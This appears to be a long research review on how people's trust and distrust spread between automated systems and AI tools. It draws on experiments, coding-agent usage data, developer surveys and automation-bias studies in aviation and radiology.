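In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people do a tracking task that simulated a drone flight while they watched two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid that reported failures, and participants could follow or ignore it. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). People trusted a perfect aid less when it appeared beside an unreliable one. Keller and Rice concluded that participants had merged their experience with both aids into a single estimate for the whole system.

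Merging also raises trust in the faulty aid. If one aid is right 100% of the time and the other 75%, someone who merges them completely will treat both as right 87.5% of the time, so she will check the good aid too often and the faulty one too rarely. A manager who merged the chatbot and the dashboard this way would become more suspicious of the less reliable product only if she had trusted it more than the other.

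The participants all came from one university, and the unreliable aid made up half of the system. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids. They also dropped the tracking task and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. According to Rice and colleagues, people's use of the perfect aids still suffered. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) gave people information and feedback about four such aids. This improved overall performance, but how often people agreed with each aid still suggested that trust was largely system-wide.

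A later experiment by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, with at most one unreliable aid, which was right 70% of the time. Rice and colleagues report that people still grouped the aids together. If people had judged every aid by the group's average reliability of 96.25%, the perceived reliability of each perfect aid should have fallen by less than 4 points. False alarms spread distrust more than missed failures did.

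Distrust also spreads when people only imagine a fault. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those who imagined the oxygen masks dropping by mistake reported less trust in other equipment, such as the autopilot and the landing gear, than those who imagined an uneventful flight. In a second study, with 120 people, a story about a faulty fuel light in a rental car had a similar effect. Participants who felt more negatively about failing automation in general lost more trust, while age, income and education did not predict the loss.

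*System Wide Trust*, a similar study by Mehta and Rice of 392 people in the United States and India, found that the oxygen mask failure also lowered trust in the pilots, the flight attendants and the airline's chief executive. Emotion accounted for part of the effect. Participants may also have reasoned that an airline with one badly maintained system probably has others, which would be a sensible inference from a shared cause. Confusion between machines presumably does not explain why they trusted the chief executive less.

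Other people distrust only the system that failed. In a study of fighter pilots working with drones, those who saw one drone err lowered their trust in that drone only. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* attributes this to experienced pilots' ability to tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes a similar result from the 1990s. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed, and found that trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

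Lopez and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflicting results. Lee and Moray's participants returned over several days, whereas most experiments last about an hour, so people may need time to learn each component's record. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust also imposed time limits or a second task, which may have left people too busy to judge each aid separately. Workload can't be the whole explanation, since Rice and Geels found system-wide trust without a second task.

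### Failures by AI and failures by people

The aids in each of these experiments belonged to the same aircraft or plant. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested whether distrust spreads between AI systems in different places. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care was cut from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make such mistakes in Kentucky.

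The table gives the average ratings from this study and five further comparisons.

| Failure described | People in study | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks, judged by technology workers | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, usual error rate given | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
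| Same, in a study that also varied perceived similarity | 403 in all | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Same study, after a note that the systems or people differ | 403 in all | 4.64 | 4.45 |

People generalized the algorithm's failure more than the person's in every comparison except the last. Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that most people see members of their own group as varied and outsiders as much alike, and participants placed algorithms firmly among the outsiders. In the study of 502 people, participants rated the algorithms' similarity to one another at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. This difference statistically accounted for most of the effect.

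That analysis is weaker than it looks, because participants rated similarity after predicting the second failure and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The last two rows are better evidence. The researchers told some participants that each state used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common. The gap between algorithms and people then shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer significant. However, this was close to telling people not to generalize. These studies also lacked a comparison group that hadn't read about a failure, so they can't show how much trust in the second algorithm fell.

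Technology workers generalized from one AI system to others about as much as everyone else did, and the effect did not vary with scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge. A manager who understands language models could therefore still treat all AI products as much the same.

Human oversight made people think errors were less likely. After reading about an algorithm's failure, people rated the likelihood of error at 5.39 for another algorithm working alone, but at 4.30 for one that only assisted a person. The lower rating was no higher than the 4.60 they gave a person after reading about another person's failure. In software such as ServiceNow's, a project manager can edit the model's report before publishing it. Colleagues who know this may stop applying their doubts about AI to the report, even if the manager changed nothing.

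Participants in these studies read about mistakes, whereas praise tends to make people doubt motives. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) addresses motive more closely, using a story about deliberate wrongdoing. An assistant, either a chatbot or a person, installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In a control version, the assistant installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human ones, were to act immorally in various ways.

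Among 720 people, the story raised suspicion of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7, and of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ reliably. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans. Suspicion of AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while suspicion of humans changed little, from 4.05 to 4.15.

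Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are, but they did not test this. Familiarity could explain the result equally well. People have met thousands of others, so they learn almost nothing new about humans in general from one dishonest human assistant, but many participants had little experience with AI and could learn more from one dishonest AI. If familiarity is the explanation, the effect should weaken as people use more AI systems.

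### One assistant with three tasks

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, asked whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people avoid unrelated ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, report that it does, and that the effect works through people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. Their own experiment is closer to the manager's situation because each participant used the same AI for different jobs.

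The 240 participants, all American adults, used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Biswas and colleagues scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

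People carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. When their belief about its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3.0 points higher at the start of the next in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues consider any carryover irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since an assistant's record on one task is some evidence about its general quality. A carryover of 0.3 or 0.4 points per point could be about right by the benchmark for justified transfer derived earlier.

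A correlation of this kind could also arise because some people rate everything highly. Before seeing any of the AI's answers on a task, participants expected its accuracy to be about 8 points higher for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. The main analysis accounts for stable differences between people, which may be why its estimate is lower.

The varied task order provides better evidence of a causal effect. When the researchers left reported beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted people's starting belief in the next one. But the AI always did worst on grammar and best on pictures, so participants may have been reacting partly to the type of task they had just finished.

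Within each task, people learned too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared their changes in belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. If a starting belief carries as much weight as $n_0$ earlier observations, then after result number *t* the belief should change by

$$\Delta = \frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *m* is the belief just before the result. The researchers estimated $n_0$ by asking participants in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Actual changes were about half as large as the formula required.

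Suppose the manager initially believes that a dashboard is right 60% of the time, gives that belief the weight of ten observations, and then finds that nine of its next ten scores are right. Her estimate should rise to 75%. If she updated at half that rate, it would rise only to about 67% or 68%. She might also wait months to find out whether a health score was right, whereas participants saw the truth after every round. Any belief she carries over from the chatbot could therefore last much longer than the participants' beliefs did in the experiment.

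This carryover would still have a modest effect on how many decisions people hand to the AI. Participants handed over more decisions when they thought the AI was more accurate, and the log-odds of handing one over rose by about 1.7 as their estimate of its accuracy went from 0 to 100%. If errors in one task lowered someone's estimate by 30 points, their starting estimate in the next task would fall by 9 to 13 points. Someone who would otherwise let the AI make half of the decisions would then let it make about 45% of them.

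Trust also carries over. If the manager distrusts the chatbot's compliments but finds it good at summarizing contracts, she may expect the dashboard to be accurate too, and so trust its 87 more.

### When people see two systems as one

Lopez and colleagues tried to change whether people saw a system as one thing or several. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through voice assistants. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the rest had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice. All the rooms worked perfectly in the first part of the experiment, but the living room failed 40% of the time in the second. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

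| Assistants | Room | Trust before the fault | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 |
| One | Average of the other three | 46 | 65 |
| Four | Living room (faulty) | 45 | 24 |
| Four | Average of the other three | 45 | 42 |

With four assistants, only trust in the living room changed significantly. With one assistant, the fault coincided with a change in trust in every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. However, trust in the working rooms rose, whereas spreading distrust would have lowered it. They note an earlier study in which a reliable machine also seemed more trustworthy beside an unreliable one. The same contrast could make a sober-looking dashboard seem more reliable beside a chatbot that flatters too obviously.

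The number of voices did not reliably affect how often people used each room's automation. The experiment therefore shows that separate identities can change the trust people report, but it does not show that they change behavior.

Distrust of one system may spread to others even when they look different. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which four drones differed in color, size and wing shape. Distrust of one drone still spread to the others, perhaps because participants saw them all as the same kind of thing. In a study by Longoni and colleagues, telling people that the algorithms came from different contractors did stop them from generalizing. Telling people where systems come from may therefore matter more than how the systems look.

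People also seem to separate humans from the machines they work with. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants evaluated a technician supported by AI. The technician's errors lowered trust in the technician but did not significantly affect trust in the AI. This fits the idea that distrust spreads within a category, although the nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

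Users can form these categories only from what they know and see. Lopez and colleagues point out that people divide a system into parts because of how complex it appears, not because of its software. Distrust may therefore spread between two chatbots from rival companies, which look alike and are both labelled "AI", even if they share no faults. It may also fail to spread where it would be justified, such as between a chatbot and a dashboard that run on the same model but look unrelated.

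### From errors to praise

Most of these experiments began with an obvious error, such as a wrong answer or a false alarm. The manager may not count "great plan" as an error. If she takes it as politeness, she won't think the chatbot is any less accurate, so she will have no new doubt to carry over to other tools. Even if she realizes that the chatbot overlooked problems in her plan, its failure is more like a missed warning than a false alarm, and missed warnings spread less distrust.

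A rough calculation shows how weak the carryover could be. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, an explicit warning about sycophancy lowered trust in a chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations. Biswas and colleagues found that about a third of a difference in beliefs carried over to the next task. If the same fraction applied here, the warning would lower initial trust in the dashboard by about 0.04 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting so small an effect, researchers would need

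$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.04^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

people in each group. Months of seeing a chatbot praise bad work might have a larger effect than a banner, but no one has measured it.

Doubts about motive could spread differently. Manoli and colleagues used a story that made people suspicious of AIs in general, so a manager who decides that her chatbot is insincere might extend that judgment to other AI products. But the story involved sabotage, which is much worse than flattery, and the researchers measured moral judgments rather than trust in a number. For her distrust to reach a dashboard, the manager would also have to think the dashboard could have a motive.

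All of this assumes she knows an AI produced the score. Participants in the experiments on algorithms and assistants always knew what they were judging, but a dashboard may not mention that it uses a language model, and many users of such products don't know it is there. A label naming the model would let her connect the score with her chatbot, but any good opinion she has of the chatbot's work would then carry over along with her distrust.

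## Records of use and surveys, with code tools as the main case

Users of coding tools, unlike many dashboard users, know that an AI wrote what they see, so they can apply any doubts about AI to it. The use of code tools is also much better documented than the use of dashboards, because companies log what users accept and reject, and developers answer large surveys every year. These records can show whether people treat a model's finished work less critically than its replies, and whether those who say they distrust AI act on it, but they don't track individuals from a chatbot's praise to another product.

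### Finished products in a chat

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compares conversations in which the chatbot Claude produced an artifact with conversations in which it did not. An artifact is a finished-looking product such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The sample was 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, and 1,209 of them included an artifact. A language model judged whether the user had shown each of 11 behaviors that Anthropic associates with skilled use of AI. The table compares the two groups on seven of these behaviors.

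| Behavior | With artifact | Without | Difference (points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 | +30% |
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 | +51% |
| Gives examples | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 | +34% |
| Refines the work over several turns | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 | +11% |
| Spots missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 | −25% |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 | −40% |
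| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 | −20% |

People who wanted an artifact gave more direction and did less visible checking. Fact-checking was two-fifths less common, although the drops are small in percentage points because few people check anything in any conversation. The drops are unlikely to be due to chance. If the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 2.3 to 5.1 points for fact-checking and from about 1 to 5 points for questioning the reasoning.

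The comparison may understate the difference. People who refined their work over several turns questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for those who did not, partly because a longer exchange gives more chances to object. Refinement was more common in conversations with artifacts, so on those rates alone they should have had about 1.4 points more questioning. They had 3.1 points less, which suggests a gap of about 4.5 points between artifact and other conversations with the same level of refinement.

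Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but offers two other explanations. People may use artifacts for tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a screen layout, or they may check the result outside the chat by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. A little outside checking could explain the drop in fact-checking. If about one in 26 of the artifact users who checked no facts in the chat checked them elsewhere, and no one in the other conversations did, both groups would have checked facts at the same rate.

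The drop in spotting missing context may also have occurred because users who explain their goal and give examples at the start leave less missing context to point out later. The index also doesn't count errors, and people should question good reasoning less often than bad, so it can't show whether artifact users were too trusting or just had less to object to.

Even so, the result is relevant to the manager because an artifact on Claude.ai appears in the same product as the conversation, so these users could hardly have forgotten that an AI made it. If finished work does make people less skeptical, telling them that an AI made it may not be enough to restore their skepticism.

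### What developers say about AI code

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. But 47.1% used the tools daily and another 17.7% weekly. The share of developers using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust fell from 2024 to 2025 while use rose.

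A developer can distrust a tool and still use it every day, for example by treating its code as a draft to correct. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticizes software researchers, including some at companies that sell such tools, for counting accepted code as a sign of trust. Developers may accept a suggestion because they face a deadline or because little depends on it. Even if acceptance did measure trust, it wouldn't show whether the trust was deserved.

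Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how far people trust AI output as part of their work. The 14,304 people who answered chose as follows.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
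| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows and reports that the share with some level of trust rose from 31% to more than 87% in a year, but the two years offered different answers. A developer who checks every line could have said in 2025 that she distrusted the accuracy of AI, then chosen the top row in 2026 without changing her mind. Of those who answered in 2026, 93% either attached a condition to their trust or withheld it for most tasks, so the increase does not show that developers have stopped being skeptical.

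Our World in Data notes that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey. It also notes that the question about AI use changed in 2026, so comparisons within one year are safer. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports from the 2025 survey that 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Practice may build trust, or people who distrust the tools may use them less. Experienced developers typically distrust AI the most.

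Developers seem to keep AI away from the riskiest work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they know, and only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems. Daws (2026) reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that developers still use manual checks to decide what goes live.

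People's own accounts of checking are less reliable. In the 2026 survey, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for an AI to cite its sources, but only 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI's answer. Others may check elsewhere, but most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, so a developer's belief that sources matter is weak evidence that she reads them.

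### Approving an agent's actions

Usage records from coding agents let us compare these opinions with behavior. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

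Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. That is plausible, but people who approve everything automatically can object only by interrupting. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make trust appear to grow with experience even if nobody's trust had changed.

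Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but an agent can also go wrong in more ways on a complex task.

When Claude Code asked for permission, users agreed 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a controlled coding study, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it and the rest approved. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

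Suppose that these testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve all commands. Then the hit rate is 0.97, the false alarm rate is 0.864, and

$$d' = 1.88 - 1.10 = 0.78, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.88 + 1.10) = -1.49$$

Their discernment would be about the same as reader A's in the earlier example, and they would be even more inclined to accept. Users at work may do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publish an unflattering number, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. New sessions on most individual and team plans have used that check by default since August 2026, so later approval rates will be weak evidence of what users think.

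Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Both came from the same agent in the same product, so a single level of skepticism toward the model can't explain both figures. Plans may have needed changing more often, since the agent has to guess what the user wants. They also appear less often than permission requests and are easier to read. If those two differences lead users to scrutinize plans more, a health score would probably get little scrutiny, because it is as terse as a command and the manager sees dozens of them.

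The same person may also trust an agent more for some tasks than for others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline and emailing a professor. Their trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10 out of 5, and their wish to approve the action first was highest, at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not cause the same concern, apparently because the students could verify the answer and nothing had been sent yet.

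The sample is small and the results are ratings, but they suggest that people become wary when an AI does something that others will see and nobody can undo. Reading a score of 87 involves no such action, and when the manager later takes the irreversible step of dropping the project from the agenda, it feels like her own decision.

### Running the code

Developers can test code by running it, and a program with a serious mistake often stops with an error message. A chatbot's praise for a bad plan gives no such warning. Developers can therefore find out within minutes whether their doubts about code were justified, and learn from the result. This may be why so many of them base their trust on whether they can verify the output.

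Running code reveals only the errors that the run triggers. ADTmag reports that developers' most common complaint is code that is "almost right". It looks plausible and compiles, meaning that the computer can translate it into a program, but it still wastes their time. Suppose the manager asks a coding agent for a small tool that lists overdue tasks. The tool runs and shows a neat table, but it leaves out every task for which nobody entered a due date, and nothing on the screen would make her suspect that tasks are missing.

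Automated tests have the same weakness. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. How much a pass should reassure someone depends on how often wrong code would also pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

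Suppose that 70% of an agent's programs are right and that right programs always pass their tests. If 40% of the wrong ones also pass, a pass raises the chance that a program is right from 70% to 85%. Now suppose the agent also wrote the tests, and built the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. If 80% of wrong programs then pass, a pass raises the chance only to 74%, although the manager sees the same green tick in both cases.

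Security flaws are especially hard to notice because an insecure program usually works normally until someone attacks it. In a 2023 experiment, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Current models are far better at programming than the one in that assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how secure AI-written code is now. But misplaced confidence has persisted with newer models, at least among people who can't program. Pochampally and colleagues cite research by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in code analyses written by an AI, even after an explicit warning that it makes mistakes.

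Many people who aren't programmers now use coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using a language model to infer each user's occupation and judge the outcome. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved "verified success" 34% of the time, and everyone else did so 29% of the time. Managers did slightly better than software engineers.

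These figures don't show that non-programmers can tell good code from bad. A success counted as verified only if the session contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history, or the user saying that it worked. The manager's incomplete list of overdue tasks would count as a verified success if she thanked the agent for it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happened to the code after the session.

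Knowledge of the task mattered more than occupation. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code, compared with 5% to 7% for the other users. Part of this link may come from the method, because the model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify. Someone who asks for tests seems more expert and is also more likely to get passing tests.

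Still, subject knowledge plausibly helps. An accountant who can't program may know which figures a report must reconcile, and the manager may remember an overdue task that is missing from the list.

### Workers and the public

Developers are unusual in being able to test much of what AI gives them. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people in a wide range of office and professional jobs, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The analysis accounted for the type of task and people's general trust in AI.

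This suggests that the manager would check a score more closely if she doubted the model's competence, but the survey can't establish cause. Lee and colleagues also didn't check the AI's output, so some of the confident workers may have been right to think less about it. They point out that people find it hard to observe their own thinking. Judging that thinking by the finished work would be no better, because someone may consider an AI's text carefully and then use it unchanged.

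Participants' reasons for not thinking critically included lack of time, the view that checking wasn't part of their job, and too little knowledge of the subject to improve on the AI's answer. A dashboard could strengthen all three, because it is meant to save time, someone else is usually responsible for its figures, and it covers projects its readers don't run.

Participants could describe only the AI they knew they had used. A manager who reads AI-written health scores every morning could honestly tell a researcher that she never uses AI at work. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, only 30% recognized AI in all six everyday examples. About two-thirds recognized it in a customer service chatbot, and about half recognized it in an email spam filter, where it works in the background. The survey took place before most office software contained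 language models, and public awareness has probably changed since. No comparable figure seems to exist for dashboards or automated reports.

### Following the same users between products

Companies that run both a chatbot and a coding tool could learn more from their logs by linking each person's activity in the two. A simple correlation might only reflect how suspicious each person is by nature, so a sudden change in one product would make a better test. Suppose an update makes the chatbot flatter people noticeably more, while the coding tool stays exactly as it was. The company could then compare how plan rejections change among people who use both products and among those who use only the coding tool:

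$$\text{carry-over} = (R_{after} - R_{before})_{both} - (R_{after} - R_{before})_{code\ only}$$

If rejections rose from 39% to 43% in the group with both products and from 39% to 40% in the other, the estimate would be 3 percentage points. The plans would be no worse than before, so the extra rejections would probably come from doubts people picked up in the chat. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

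The same comparison would be harder with a dashboard. If only 30% of its users knew that a model was involved, and the share of scores those users accepted fell by 10 percentage points after the update, the overall share would fall by only 3 points. To measure discernment as well as skepticism, the company would also have to plant errors or wait to see how the projects turned out.

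## Automation bias among professionals and lay users

Usage logs seldom show whether the output someone accepted was right, so researchers who study automation plant errors and count how many people accept them. They have done this since the 1990s, mostly with cockpit displays and medical software that did not compliment users. If people also accept these systems' errors, the manager's habit of discounting compliments protects against only a small part of the risk.

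### Errors in the cockpit

Researchers divide automation bias errors into commission errors (following a wrong instruction or warning) and omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). A manager reading a project dashboard could make an omission error by overlooking a problem in a project marked green, or a commission error by pulling staff off a project that was doing well because it was marked red.

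In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights, looking for two kinds of error: missing problems the automation didn't flag and following it when it was wrong. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. When pilots described their decisions afterward, they tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, so even a sincere account of careful checking can be wrong.

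*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simpler experiment that shows how an aid both helps and harms performance. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and said what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly, with some figures calculated from the reported averages.

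| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Using the aid was sensible in that it improved the total score. But students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions even though a correct gauge was on the same screen. They gained 11.2 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost 6.2 on the twelve where the aid was silent or wrong. They would have been better off without it if an error on one of those twelve were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary error.

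These students underestimated the aid. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but their average estimates were 81% and 82%. They had good reason to keep watching the gauges, since they believed the aid missed nearly a fifth of events, yet they still missed two in five of the events it left out.

In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 48 pairs work together, all with the automated aid. On average, they made 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors, and working with a partner didn't significantly change either number. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, which may explain why they caught so little, but a colleague who glances at the manager's dashboard usually has other work too.

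### Attention and workload

People may neglect a gauge they know to be accurate because their attention is elsewhere. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role in explaining complacency, or too little monitoring of an automated system. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency.

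On this account, doubting a system is of little use to someone who has no time to act on the doubt. Suppose the manager's dashboard lists 40 projects, of which 8 are red and 32 are green, and that 3 of the green ones are really in trouble. She has time to look closely at ten. If she takes the 8 red ones and 2 green ones at random, her chance of finding even one of the three hidden problems is

$$1 - \frac{29}{32} \times \frac{28}{31} \approx 0.18$$

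Her opinion of language models would affect this calculation only if she doubted the red cells as well as the green ones, and so spent less time on the projects marked red.

### Doctors and wrong AI advice

Medical trials have repeated the planted-error design with experts working in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

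*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller study in which nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). The table shows the results for both groups of readers, by experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI finding |
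|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The scan results suggest that it can protect a reader completely, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings, probably by three doctors. The mammogram study is better evidence, and in it even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI was wrong.

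The mammogram study had no condition without AI, so it can't show how much wrong suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy. Its figures also count every incorrect rating, including any that differed from the AI's. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents, counts an error as automation bias only when the doctor's answer matches the AI's wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the mammogram study measured responses to a simulated product, so its figures don't apply directly to clinical practice.

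The AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which makes this a hard test. With that mix, the least experienced radiologists would average about 62% correct and the most experienced about 71%, while anyone who copied every suggestion would get 70%. The least experienced group therefore did worse than the AI alone, because they rejected some correct suggestions and rarely caught the wrong ones.

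Some doctors who move toward an AI's answer are still thinking for themselves. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports that radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing AI output gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The paper describes these confidence-only changes as more worrying, since residents may have felt reassured without looking at the image again.

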